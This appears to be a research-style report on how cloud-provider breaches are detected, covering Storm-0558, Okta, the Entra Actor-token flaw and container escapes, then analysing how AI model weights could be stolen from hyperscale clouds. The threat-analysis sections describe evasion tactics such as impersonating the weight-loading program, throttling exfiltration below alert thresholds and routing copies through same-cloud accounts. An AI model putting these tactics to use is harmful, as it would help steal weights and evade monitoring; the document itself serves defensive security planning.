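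The intruders' median dwell time, the period they spend inside before detection, was 14 days, up from 11. It was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities. According to a summary on longform.social, the median was nine days when the victim detected the intrusion and 25 when an outsider did. Well-hidden intruders stay longer and are also more likely to escape the victim's notice until someone else reports them, so the 16-day gap does not measure how slow outsiders are.

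Mandiant classifies each case from the point of view of the organisation it is investigating, and an "external entity" can be anyone outside that organisation, such as the police, a security firm, a supplier or a customer. The 34% therefore can't be used as a rough measure of how often customers find their providers' breaches.

The 2023 Microsoft breach illustrates the problem. Suppose Mandiant had separately investigated Microsoft and each of the 22 organisations whose mail the intruders read. The State Department detected the activity internally, and Microsoft heard from State. If the other 21 organisations heard from Microsoft or the authorities, 22 of the 23 investigations, or 96%, would count as external notifications.

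Suppose Microsoft had caught the intruders first and warned all 22 customers. Microsoft's detection would count as internal and the customers' 22 as external, so the external share would again be 96%. Because the share is the same whether the customer or the provider noticed first, more data of this kind would not distinguish the two cases.

Mandiant's sample covers only targeted attacks that its consultants investigated, and the published summary gives the hours worked (more than 500,000) but not the number of investigations. A company that catches an intruder early and deals with it alone has less reason to hire Mandiant, which lowers the share of intrusions in the sample that were detected internally. The sample also leaves out companies that never learn of their intruders, which raises that share. It is not known which effect is larger.

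Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report has a much bigger sample. The 2026 edition covers more than 31,000 security incidents, over 22,000 of them confirmed data breaches, in 145 countries, according to ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). Verizon (2026) published the edition on 19 May, using data from 2025.

Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026) reports that a third party was involved in 48% of the confirmed breaches, up from 30% in the previous edition. This is the 60% relative increase in the title. The share had doubled from 15% in the 2025 edition, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025).

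These figures support the view that suppliers are a growing part of the problem, but "third party" is a broad term. Tech.co's *Verizon Study* (2025), which covers the 2025 edition, lists suppliers, vendors, hosting partners and IT support firms as third parties. Verizon's notable examples that year included thieves reusing credentials in a third party's environment, which is what happened to Snowflake's customers. The 48% therefore appears to include compromises of customer accounts as well as compromises of providers.

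One provider's breach can also produce many victims, and Expert Insights notes that Verizon cites Drift as a textbook case. If each of the roughly 700 affected organisations counts as a separate breach, a single theft of tokens adds hundreds to the total. That is a fair way to count harm, but it is of little use for estimating how often providers are compromised. The third-party share also records only that a third party was involved, not who noticed the breach.

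### Breaches missing from the record

These sources cover only breaches that somebody noticed. Undetected thefts may be rare or common, and they are unlikely to resemble the known ones, because a careful spy leaves fewer signs than a criminal who wants a ransom.

Logs can expire before anyone notices an intrusion. Mandiant found that intruders using Brickstorm, a back door designed to stay hidden, had been inside victims' systems for an average of 393 days, while many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. By the time someone notices such an intruder, the logs showing any early sign that a customer or provider overlooked have probably been deleted.

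Companies also choose what to publish. FireEye and the three customers that described their Okta detections all sell security products, and a story about catching an intruder is good advertising for them. The customers who alerted Codecov and CircleCI are known only because those two providers mentioned them. A provider that finds a small breach itself may be able to fix it without publicity, while one that hears of it from a customer knows the customer could make it public. This would make customers seem to notice breaches first more often than they do.

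Some public cases remain in dispute. In March 2025 a criminal offered login data for sale and claimed that it came from Oracle's cloud. Oracle denied that its cloud had been breached and later told customers that the intruder had reached only obsolete servers. The first public sign was the criminal's advertisement, so the case doesn't count as first detection by either a customer or the provider.

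Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and making a second catch. If they marked 40 fish and one in ten of the second catch is marked, the lake holds about 400. In principle, one could treat the breaches that customers find as the first catch and those that providers find as the second, and use the overlap to estimate how many both missed.

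Capture-recapture, which estimates how many cases went unseen from the overlap between two sets of detections, doesn't work for breaches because the first party to notice usually tells the other. After the State Department alerted Microsoft, nobody could learn whether Microsoft would have found the forged tokens by itself a month later. The method also assumes that the customer and provider detect breaches independently, but a stealthy intruder is harder for both to see. The overlap would then be too large and the estimate of unseen breaches too low.

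### Which rates can be estimated

A customer noticed first in half of the ten provider breaches described so far, but that share can't be used to estimate how often this happens in general. Several of the breaches were included because a customer noticed first, and adding or dropping two or three cases would change the share substantially.

A narrower rate is easier to defend. When a provider or an investigator publishes the number of affected organisations, one can ask how many of them noticed something before anyone told them:

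| Breach | Organisations affected | Known to have noticed unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | 22 | 1 |
| Okta, 2023 | 134 | 4 |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | More than 700 | None confirmed |

These are minimum figures, since a customer may notice something and not say so. They also depend heavily on what the intruder did. In the Okta breach, all four were among the five customers whose sessions the intruder took over. Still, the typical customer in each of these breaches noticed nothing.

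Even when each customer is unlikely to notice a breach, the chance that at least one does can be high. If each of *n* affected customers has the same independent chance *p* of noticing, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 3%, roughly the Okta figure, it is 98% for 134 customers, 49% for 22, and 3% for a theft from a single customer.

Real customers differ in skill and face the same intruder, so their chances of detecting a breach are neither equal nor independent. With 700 victims, the formula makes it practically certain that a customer will detect the breach, yet no customer detection is confirmed for Drift. The number of victims still clearly matters, because an intruder who raids hundreds of tenants is more likely to hit one with a good alert rule than an intruder who wants data from only one company.

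We cannot estimate from this evidence what share of all provider compromises a customer detects first, because the total includes breaches that nobody found and breaches that providers handled privately. Requiring providers to report every confirmed compromise, including who first noticed it and when, would add the privately handled breaches to the count, but not the undetected ones.

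## Security research: provider breaches that customer logs would not show

Security researchers provide some evidence about the kind of breach that public records leave out, because they look for flaws in providers' systems and report them before any criminal is known to have used them. Their reports sometimes describe what a victim's own logs would have shown, which in several cases since 2023 was little or nothing.

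### An administrator in any tenant

Entra, Microsoft's identity system for companies and governments, holds each tenant's list of users and controls what they can access. In July 2025 the Dutch researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that he could act as any user in almost any tenant, including a Global Admin, who has full control of the tenant.

In *One Token to rule them all*, Mollema traces this to two weaknesses. Microsoft's own services used undocumented "Actor tokens" to act on a user's behalf when they exchanged data. An old programming interface, Azure AD Graph, accepted these tokens without properly checking which tenant they came from, so a token from Mollema's test tenant also worked in other tenants. The customer's login rules did not apply to Actor tokens, so no setting could have kept an intruder out. Mollema tried this only on tenants he was allowed to use. He could not test the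 separate clouds that Microsoft runs for some governments, and those clouds use their own signing keys.

What the victim could have seen depends on what the intruder did:

| Intruder's action | Record in the victim's tenant |
|---|---|
| Obtaining an Actor token | None |
| Reading users' personal details, groups and roles | None |
| Reading security policies, applications' permissions and stored keys to encrypted laptops | None |
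| Creating accounts, granting permissions or changing settings | Usually an audit entry, in the name of a real administrator |

Microsoft kept no log of the Actor tokens it issued, and any such log would have been in the intruder's tenant. The interface that replaces Azure AD Graph records individual requests. Microsoft offered such records for Azure AD Graph only in a limited preview, and Mollema knew of no tenant that had them.

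An intruder could have read the directory without leaving a record, but to reach mail, files or anything stored on Azure, they would first have had to change something, for example by creating an account with wide permissions. The log entry for that change would have looked like an administrator's ordinary work, except that it combined the administrator's login name with the display name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange. Customers had no reason to look for this combination until Mollema published a search for it.

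A developer with a private model on Azure would have seen nothing while an intruder studied who ran the tenant and which programs could open the model. The developer could have detected the intruder when it granted itself access. Asking administrators to confirm every new privileged account might have caught this, much as 1Password's employee knew that they had not requested a list of administrators. Checking only for unfamiliar names would probably have missed it.

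Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide by 17 July. On 6 August Microsoft further restricted who could request the tokens. On 4 September it listed the flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-55241. Tom Gallagher, a vice president at Microsoft's Security Response Center, told The Stack that the company had "found no evidence of abuse".

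In its catalogue entry, Microsoft told customers they didn't need to do anything. SecurityWeek thought this hid how much harm a hostile state could have done with the flaw. But customers often get no entry at all, which is worse. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that cloud providers do not always register flaws they can fix without the customer's help, and that this makes it hard for customers to judge the risk of relying on a cloud.

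The fix stopped Actor tokens from working across tenants, but Microsoft's internal services could still request them. Microsoft said in July 2025 that it had dealt with more than 1,000 cases of applications with similarly broad powers. Mollema objected that the company had not disclosed how many services still used the tokens.

### What else the stolen key could have opened

Storm-0558 is known to have used its stolen Microsoft key to read email. In July 2023 the security firm Wiz tried to work out what else the key would have opened. It first identified the key by comparing Microsoft's current list of public keys with older copies in the Internet Archive. One key that had been listed since at least 2016 had disappeared between 27 June and 5 July 2023, and its digital fingerprint matched the one Microsoft had given for the stolen key.

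According to Wiz's *Compromised Microsoft Key*, the lists also showed that the key was trusted by every application that accepted personal Microsoft accounts through the current version of Microsoft's login system. These included SharePoint, OneDrive and Teams, as well as other companies' sites with a "login with Microsoft" button.

Company accounts were safer. Wiz's *Storm-0558 Update* explains that the key could open them only in applications that checked tokens incorrectly, as Exchange did. Wiz suspected that many applications had this flaw, because Microsoft added the missing check to its software library only on 12 July 2023. Applications that accepted accounts from just one organisation rejected tokens signed with the key.

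A customer would have struggled to find out whether anyone had used the key in this way. An intruder can forge a token on their own computer, so Azure has no record of issuing it. The only possible trace is in the log of the application that accepted it, and Wiz found that most applications do not record which key signed a token. Unlike State, which had the MailItemsAccessed log for its mailboxes, the owner of an ordinary web application had only the logs its developers had chosen to build.

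Microsoft told the press that many of Wiz's claims were "speculative and not evidence-based", according to The Record's *Microsoft disputes report that Chinese hackers could have accessed suite of programs*. This surprised Wiz, because Microsoft's own security response team had reviewed the analysis. Shir Tamari, who wrote it, said in CyberScoop's *Microsoft downplays damaging report on Chinese hacking its own engineers vetted* that Microsoft's engineers had corrected his work and "eventually they approved everything". Microsoft then sent a milder statement, in which it called the scenarios hypothetical and said it had not observed them in practice. Microsoft also said it had no evidence that the technique was used on further accounts after the company invalidated the key, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft denies Chinese hackers could have cracked its cloud services too*.

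Wiz was mostly addressing what the key could open, and Microsoft what it had seen the group do. Wiz's technical case looks sound, and Microsoft never publicly identified an error in it, but that case does not show whether the group went beyond email. Jake Williams, a former hacker at the US National Security Agency, told CyberScoop that he doubted either the developers or Microsoft had the logs to settle that question. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that CISA also reviewed Microsoft's public statements and found gaps in their explanation of the key's other uses.

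Some applications also keep their own copy of Microsoft's list of keys. After Microsoft withdrew the key, these applications would have kept accepting forged tokens until they refreshed their copy, and Microsoft might not have been able to tell.

This key did not expose a developer's private model if staff could reach the model only through an application limited to the developer's own tenant. If the application also admitted personal accounts and lacked the check, a thief could have logged in as an employee and copied the model. The developer's log might then have recorded a login and a large download under that employee's name. An unusual hour or network address could have raised suspicion, but an investigator would probably have blamed a stolen password or token, as Microsoft did at first.

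### Neighbours on the same machine

AI hosting services often run several customers' models on one machine and rely on software to keep them apart. A customer can usually upload code along with a model, so the service runs one customer's code on the same machine as another customer's data.

In 2024 Wiz reported that its researchers had broken through this separation at three services: Hugging Face; Replicate, which runs models for developers; and AI Core, a service from the business software company SAP. At Hugging Face and Replicate, an attacker could have reached other customers' private models. At SAP, the exposed data included customers' files and the credentials for their accounts on other clouds. The companies fixed these flaws, so the findings are little guide to how the services work now. But the general danger remains, since the intruder in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face also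 got in through a malicious file.

Hosting services commonly run each customer's program in a container, a package that is supposed to have access only to its own files. Many of them use the Nvidia Container Toolkit, which lets programs in containers use Nvidia's chips. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* (2025) describes a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, that allowed a malicious container to escape and take full control of the machine it ran on.

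Wiz won $30,000 for demonstrating the attack at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the flaw has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10 and that Nvidia warned an attacker might read or alter data. SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw* lists proprietary AI models among the data at risk where customers share machines.

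The owner of such a model would probably not have known that someone had copied it. A model has to be in the machine's memory to run, and whoever controls the machine can normally read it there. The owner's log records activity in the owner's account, such as logins, downloads from storage and calls to the model. Copying the weights from the underlying machine involves none of these. The hosting company might have noticed a container behaving strangely or a large transfer leaving its network, but only if it was watching for them.

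The attack works only if the intruder is placed on the same machine as the model they want. A developer that rents whole machines doesn't share them with other customers, so the attack matters most to smaller developers who use shared hosting. These developers also depend on the host for the repair. Nvidia could publish a patch, but each hosting company had to install it, and a customer may have no way to check that its host has done so.

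### When the provider loses the log

A customer with a good baseline can still miss an intruder if the provider fails to deliver the logs. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers' cloud security logs* reports, citing Microsoft's preliminary review, that a bug stopped some of the company's monitoring programs from uploading log data properly, starting at about 23:00 UTC on 2 September 2024. Microsoft had introduced the bug while fixing another fault in the same system.

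The monitoring programs kept saving records locally. When they ran out of space, they overwrote the oldest records, which Microsoft cannot recover, according to its explanation in Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer’s security logs for a month*.

The losses included some of the records that customers most need to find an intruder. Mitiga lists gaps from 5 September to 3 October in three services:

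- Entra's records of logins and other activity
- security alerts in Sentinel, Microsoft's product for analysing logs
- diagnostic logs in Azure Monitor, which some customers use to trigger their own alerts

Five other services had gaps of 10 to 19 days. One was Trusted Signing, which customers use to sign software. It lost so many signature records that Microsoft underbilled customers.

Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September and had a partial workaround two weeks later. The public learned of it on 4 October, when Business Insider, which had seen a notice to customers, published *Microsoft tells customers it lost log data for key security products* (2024). The notice listed the gap in the logs as 2 to 19 September, so Microsoft presumably sent it at least two weeks after discovering the fault. The later review extended the gap to 3 October for some services.

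John Sheehan, a Microsoft vice president, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had informed all affected customers. Digitpatrox reported that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont disputed this and said he knew of at least two companies that had lost data and received no notice.

Microsoft said the failure was unrelated to a security breach, and there is no sign that an intruder exploited it. But an alert rule cannot respond to a log entry that never arrives, and a month of missing entries may look to the customer like a month of little activity. Mitiga, which sells log storage, advised customers to check their own copies of the logs for gaps even if Microsoft had not contacted them. The advice is sensible, but a partial loss is much harder to spot than a complete one.

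A smaller failure followed in Copilot Studio, a Microsoft tool for building AI agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering Agent Logging Gaps In Copilot Studio* (2026) found that from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, the service did not log certain administrative actions, including some affecting who could use an agent and how they logged in. Datadog told Microsoft on 2 September, and Microsoft had restored the logging by 5 October. By March 2026, two of the four event types Datadog had reported were again sometimes missing from the logs.

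In this case an outside researcher found the gap by taking actions that should have been logged and checking whether they were. A customer can run the same test on the actions it cares about most. It has to repeat the test because a fault can return, as the one in Copilot Studio did. It can test only its own actions, not those of someone inside the provider.

### Records of the provider's own staff

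Ordinary audit logs mainly cover what a customer's own users and programs do. Google and Microsoft also let customers see some of what the provider's employees do. Google's Access Transparency logs when Google staff access a customer's content and gives a reason, such as a support case. Under Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, an engineer who needs a customer's data must request access, which the customer can approve or refuse. Both have exceptions. For example, Google leaves out access that the law forbids it to disclose, and Microsoft's engineers can bypass Lockbox in some emergencies.

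These tools are useful if an intruder takes over a provider employee's account and uses the approved route to reach customer data. The customer might then see an access request or a record of access that matches no support case it has opened. For a private model that nobody at the provider has reason to open, even one such entry would be a strong warning.

An intruder who takes another route would probably leave no such entry. Storm-0558's forged tokens made Exchange Online treat the group as the mailbox's owner, so its access would not have triggered an approval request or a record of staff access. Someone with Mollema's tokens would have appeared as the customer's own administrator. An intruder who had escaped from a container onto the host machine would read data without using the support tools.

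The Cyber Safety Review Board proposed that every access to business data, including the provider's own, should leave a log entry for the customer. This goes further than either product. A provider would have to create the entry wherever the data is read, whoever reads it. Even then, someone with full control of the machine might be able to stop or alter the record, unless a separate system had already received a copy.

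### What "no evidence of abuse" is worth

These findings arguably show that the current system works. Researchers found the flaws, the companies fixed them, and nobody is known to have used the Entra flaw or to have stolen customers' data through the flaws that Wiz reported in hosting services. A cloud provider can also fix its service for every customer at once, as Microsoft did within three days of Mollema's report. If customers had needed to install the fix themselves, many would still have been exposed months later.

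This is fair about the repairs, but researchers do not always find a flaw before attackers do. Storm-0558 was exploiting the missing check in Exchange Online before Microsoft knew about it.

The claim that nobody abused a flaw also depends on the provider's ability to see abuse. Let *p* be the chance, before anyone searches, that somebody used the flaw, and let *q* be the chance that the provider's search would find such use if it had occurred. If the search finds nothing, and we ignore false alarms, the remaining chance is

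*p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*).

Suppose *p* is 10%. If the provider has complete logs and *q* is 90%, a search that finds nothing reduces the chance of abuse to about 1%. If the logs are poor and *q* is 20%, the chance falls only to about 8%, so the customer has learned very little. In both cases, the provider can truthfully say that it found no evidence of abuse.

For the Entra flaw, *q* was probably high for some kinds of abuse. An intruder who took over tenants on a large scale would have had to make changes, and most changes left log entries with the odd combination of names, which Microsoft could search for across all its customers. Customers who had kept their logs long enough could also run Mollema's search themselves, so they did not have to rely entirely on Microsoft's word. It is much harder to judge whether Microsoft would have found an intruder who only read directories. Mollema reports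 that Microsoft based its conclusion on internal telemetry, but Microsoft's public statement does not describe what that telemetry recorded or how far back it went.

Past cases give some reason for caution. Microsoft had no logs that could show how its signing key left the company. In a correction to its account of that theft, Microsoft (2023) also acknowledged limitations in the software that scans for credentials where they should not be. During the 14 days that Okta searched for the wrong type of event, it could have truthfully said it had found no evidence of a breach.

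A provider could make its assurance far more informative, without revealing anything useful to attackers, by stating how long the flaw had existed, which records it had searched, how far back those records went, and whether they showed the researcher's own tests. The last detail is a particularly good check because the researcher knows exactly what the search should find.

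## Threat analysis: what the cases imply for model weights in a hyperscale cloud

No intruder in the breaches described so far is known to have stolen a leading AI developer's model weights. Anyone assessing that risk has to reason from thefts of email, support files and business records, and ask what traces the same intruders would have left if they had gone after model weights.

The weights are stored as very large files, usually encrypted. When a machine starts running the model, a program reads the files, calls the cloud's key service (which holds the encryption keys) to decrypt them, and loads the weights into the memory of the machine's chips. A thief who copies the files may leave up to three traces in the developer's logs: a read of the weight files by an unfamiliar identity, a decryption request when no machine is starting, and an unusual volume of data leaving the network.

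### Three routes to the weights

Storm-0558 forged login tokens with Microsoft's key, the Okta intruder stole tokens from support files, and the Snowflake thieves used customers' passwords. The table shows what a developer could see if an attacker used each route to reach its weights.

| Route | Developer runs the model on rented machines | Cloud company serves the model |
|---|---|---|
| Forged provider identity | File reads and decryption requests in the name of a real employee or program; nothing if the intruder works beneath the developer's account | Nothing; any trace is in the provider's logs |
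| Stolen support data | A session with no login before it, then unusual reads; nothing about the theft of the support file | Usually nothing, unless a stolen token also opens the developer's own account |
| Stolen developer credentials | A login from a new place, an unfamiliar program, unusual reads and outbound traffic | The same traces, but only for the copy that the developer keeps |

An intruder with a stolen signing key can choose whom to impersonate. A careful one would pick the program that loads weights onto new machines, because it reads the files all day and a few more reads under its name would not raise an alarm. The developer could still catch the theft by comparing reads and decryption requests with its own record of the machines it has started. Any request that matches no machine is suspect, even if it carries the loading program's name. Google's database of issued tokens works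 on much the same principle.

This check needs a log of the reads. CloudTrail, the audit log on AWS, records the use of encryption keys by default, but it records reads of individual stored files only if the customer turns that on and pays for it. The State Department's mailbox log was also a paid option in 2023.

The decryption request may be the better signal, because some clouds let a customer hold the encryption keys in a system outside the provider's control. An intruder inside the provider would then have to send a request to the customer's system to decrypt the weights, and could not delete the record of it. But this encryption protects only stored files, so an intruder could still read the weights from a running machine's memory without leaving the customer a record.

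Support data is a less obvious danger. A developer whose machines keep failing may send diagnostic files to the cloud provider, and these can contain session tokens, as files sent to Okta did. A snapshot of a machine's memory could even contain part of the weights. The largest models are spread over many chips, so one snapshot would expose only a fraction of the model, but a stolen token could give access to the rest. The developer cannot see when someone at the provider opens the files, but it can record what it sent and when, which is how BeyondTrust traced its attack to Okta. When the provider serves the model, its own engineers may create these files, and the developer may never know they exist.

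The developer is best placed to deal with a thief who uses the developer's own stolen credentials. It has the relevant logs if it has turned them on, and it can shut the thief out without help, as AT&T could have done. The second hosting arrangement is safer against this threat because the developer has no access to the accounts in which AWS runs the developer's models for Bedrock, so a thief with the developer's passwords should have none either. But the developer still keeps its own copy of the model, and every company that serves the model needs another.

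### A short list of readers, and a thief who needs one copy

Access to weights should be easier to monitor than access to email, because few people or programs have any reason to open a weight file. The State Department's analysts had to learn the normal behaviour of every application that opened mailboxes across the department. The US research organisation RAND points out that weights "can be centralized and secured", unlike the ideas behind a model, which are spread across code, documents and people's heads.

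Some developers' rules make unauthorised access stand out even more. Anthropic requires two people to approve access to its weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's reading of the company's own assessment. If every approved access has a request behind it, an access without one is immediately suspicious. 1Password's employee was similarly sure that the list of administrators was suspicious, because nobody had asked for it.

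Programs' access to the weights is harder to monitor than people's. A large service constantly starts and stops machines, and researchers copy the model to test, compress or retrain it. Each new machine or copy adds a legitimate reader and another place where a thief's reads could look normal. The baseline of normal access stays clear only if the developer limits the number of copies.

A thief of model weights also has advantages that an email thief lacks. Storm-0558 had to keep returning for new mail, and each visit gave State another chance to notice. A weight thief can finish after one successful copy, so the roughly two days State took to notice may be far too slow. Microsoft could end the email theft by making the forged tokens useless, but no provider can withdraw a copied model from somebody else's computers. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* (a Greek report) notes that whoever holds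 such a copy can run it without the restrictions the developer imposes on the public version.

A government that stole a model would also have no need to reveal the theft. Unlike the Snowflake thieves, it would have no ransom to collect, and a warned developer would look for the way in and close it. The theft might come to light only through an intelligence agency, or through a rival model that resembled the stolen one too closely.

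Late detection still has some value, because developers replace their best models often. A developer that discovers in March that someone copied its model in January has lost control of that model, but it may be able to protect the next one. A government that knows about the theft can also prepare for what the thief might do with the model.

### How slowly a thief can copy a model

Mistral Large 4 has a published size of 1.05 trillion parameters, or individual weights. At one byte each, they take up 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. A one-gigabit-per-second connection, which some homes have, would transfer them in about 2.3 hours.

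A thief who fears an alert on large transfers can go slower. The necessary speed is the number of bits divided by the time available:

| Time available | Speed needed |
|---|---|
| 2.3 hours | 1 Gbit/s |
| 10 days, from State's report to Microsoft's discovery of the forgery | 9.7 Mbit/s |
| 17 days, BeyondTrust's wait for Okta's confirmation | 5.7 Mbit/s |
| 122 days, Mandiant's median time to detection for espionage | 0.8 Mbit/s |

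The 17-day copy uses about as much bandwidth as one high-definition video stream. Whether the developer would notice depends on how much other traffic leaves its network. If its service sends users four million characters of text a second, at one byte each, that traffic is 32 Mbit/s. The 17-day copy would raise it by 18%, and the 122-day copy by 2.5%. An alert rule could catch the first copy if normal traffic were steady, but daily changes in demand would probably hide the second.

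A firm limit on outbound traffic works better than an alert. If the developer in this example capped the total at 33 Mbit/s, a thief would have only 1 Mbit/s available when the service was fully busy, and copying the weights would take 97 days. The thief would have more bandwidth at night, unless the limit fell with demand. The limit only delays the theft, so the developer would have to use the extra weeks to find the thief.

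These calculations assume that the data leaves through a connection the developer controls. A thief inside the provider might instead copy the files to a rented account in the same cloud, where moving a terabyte is routine, and send them out from there. The developer's limit would not apply to that transfer, and only the provider could see it.

A smaller model, or one compressed to half a byte per parameter, takes less time, and one stored at two bytes per parameter takes twice as long.

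### One victim or twenty-two

The chance that at least one victim notices a breach also depends on the number of victims. The Microsoft case had 22. If each had a 5% chance of noticing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would notice is 1 − 0.95<sup>22</sup>, or 68%. With only one victim, it is 5%.

The 5% rate and the independence are both assumptions. One in 22 is close to 5%, but one case is not enough to establish a rate, and customers who get the same kinds of logs are likely to miss the same things.

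Few companies train models that a foreign state would make this much effort to steal. On these assumptions, an intruder who stole from four of them through the same provider would face a 19% chance of detection, compared with 68% for 22 victims. If the intruder stole from only one developer, that developer would need a 68% chance of noticing the theft itself to match the 22-victim figure. It might reach that if it runs its own machines, logs reads of the weights, and has few legitimate readers. If the cloud company serves the model and keeps the logs, the developer's own chance of noticing is close to zero.

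A thief can also lose this advantage by using the same key against several customers, since any one of them might detect it. If Storm-0558 had used its key to reach model weights as well as email, detection by an analyst at the State Department might also have protected an AI developer that had noticed nothing, so a patient group would save such a key for its most valuable target.

### What the developers have published

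Anthropic introduced limits on outbound traffic in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that limiting the transfer rate gives the defender an advantage because model weights are so large, and that the company's systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth suggests a theft. The company hoped eventually to set the limits so low that a thief would struggle to finish undetected, "even if an attacker has otherwise significantly compromised our systems". The 97-day example uses the same reasoning. Anthropic has not published the limit, so outsiders cannot work out how much time it gives defenders.

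ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is Anthropic's name for a set of protections against misuse and theft. When Anthropic introduced them, it described the security measures as protecting weights from non-state attackers.

By August 2026 the list had grown to ten controls, according to a summary by ai.rud.is. Some would help directly against the methods attackers used on Okta's and Snowflake's customers. Privileged cloud identities must log in again every hour, which shortens the useful life of a stolen session token. Anthropic's network rules block privileged operations from unapproved locations, and a similar rule would probably have stopped the Snowflake thieves.

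These controls are less reassuring if the provider itself is compromised, because its own systems may have to enforce them. The customer's login rules did not apply to Mollema's Entra tokens. Anthropic also redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six. The redaction is understandable, since the caveats would be useful to a thief, but outsiders can't judge whether any of the redacted caveats concerns the cloud companies.

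Anthropic says its full set of protections covers criminals, activists and corporate spies, but that sophisticated insiders and states with previously unknown ways of breaking in are out of scope. It says no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers. It expects the problem to get harder, partly because it is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies in maturity. Storm-0558 comes close to the kind of attacker Anthropic excludes.

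The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. As its models become capable of automating research, the company also plans to collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious insiders. It calls this state "eyes on everything". The plan would help an analyst match file reads with machine starts, but it covers Anthropic's own development, and the logs of a service like Bedrock belong to AWS.

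The policy also includes research projects, which Anthropic had launched by April 2026, on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It recommends much stronger security across the industry for the most dangerous capabilities, but does not commit Anthropic to reaching that level alone. None of the measures it lists against theft is specific to a compromised cloud provider.

OpenAI's and Google's own frameworks call for stronger security as models become more capable. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI once named Microsoft, its "technology partner", when describing how it kept its weights under control. The statement treated Microsoft as part of the protection and did not present it as a possible route for attackers. Google runs its leading models on its own infrastructure, so it has no outside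 provider to persuade when something looks wrong, but it also has no customer with separate logs who might notice what Google missed.

### How RAND's levels deal with the provider

The developers' security targets often refer to a scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024). The scale runs from level 1, for a company that could stop amateurs, to level 5, for one that could stop the most capable states. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

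A compromised cloud provider fits best under what RAND's report calls supply chain attacks. *Picking AI's Brain*, a guide to the report by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists "targeting vendor access to critical systems" in that category. So RAND covers the danger as one attack route among many.

Confidential computing, one of the report's recommendations, would help more against this route than any log. The hardware keeps data encrypted while a program uses it, so neither the machine's operator nor a thief who controlled the host could read it, even if nobody noticed the theft. The developer would still have to trust the company that made the hardware. For Amazon's Trainium chips, that company is also the cloud provider, so some of the original problem would return.

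The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), inspired by RAND's levels, sets out requirements for level 5, which is meant to stop even the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. It argues that AI data centres need their own security standards. A developer that rents machines cannot bring a data centre up to such a standard unless the owner agrees.

The leading developers are still some way from this. The Financial Times reported in 2026, citing two people familiar with security assessments, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* adds that Reuters could not verify the report. Some retellings give a lower rating, including Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, which places both companies below level 3.

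According to Newsit, a company at level 3 can repel ordinary attacks but is exposed to espionage by technically advanced states. Anthropic replied that it needed to invest more in defending against such states and that protecting the strongest models was a matter of national security. OpenAI said it had many layers of protection and used AI in them. Anthropic's answer is consistent with its risk report, which makes the unnamed sources more believable.

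*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post from November 2025, argued that a developer's weight security is "at most as good as its compute providers' security". According to the post, Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate spies, which should include spies employed by the companies that host its weights. Anthropic probably could not stop them, the post argued, so it was probably breaking its promise. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied to the post.

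The claim about providers is roughly right for any provider that can read the weights, and a developer that uses three clouds is only as secure as the weakest of them. The charge of a broken promise is less certain because it depends on who counts as an insider. The post calls it an extreme stretch to apply that word to a cloud company's staff. It also offers a guess that Anthropic saw little danger here because a cloud company that tried to steal the weights would very likely be caught.

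If that is Anthropic's reasoning, it may be sound for Amazon's executives, who would risk their business and possibly prison. It does not apply to an outsider who has broken into Amazon, such as a foreign intelligence service, which risks losing only a stolen key. A developer that trusts its provider's honesty still has to ask how well the provider would notice an intruder using the provider's own powers.

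### What to settle with the provider beforehand

BeyondTrust had to reach Okta's security team through the support staff. A developer whose weights may be leaving at 1 Gbit/s does not have time to start with a support ticket. It needs a named contact on the provider's security team who can open an investigation at any hour, and a deputy for weekends, since a customer may report an alert on a Friday, as the State Department did.

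The customer and the provider also need a way to talk that does not depend on the provider's own login system or email, because an intruder who can forge identities there could read the conversation. In November 2023, an intruder at Cloudflare viewed tickets about the company's response to the Okta breach.

A right to raw logs would help a developer diagnose a breach. BeyondTrust could tell that Okta's logs were incomplete only because it had obtained them. A developer should ask for logs of every access to the storage and machines that hold its weights, including access by the provider's staff, as the Cyber Safety Review Board proposed for business data. The provider should send these logs continuously to a place outside its own cloud, so that a copy survives if an intruder deletes the originals.

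Cloud companies have reasons to refuse, because raw logs can reveal how a provider defends itself and, on a service like Bedrock, may include other customers' prompts. But a record of who read a weight file doesn't need to contain any prompts. If even that record is too sensitive to share, an independent auditor could hold it and run the developer's alert rules on it.

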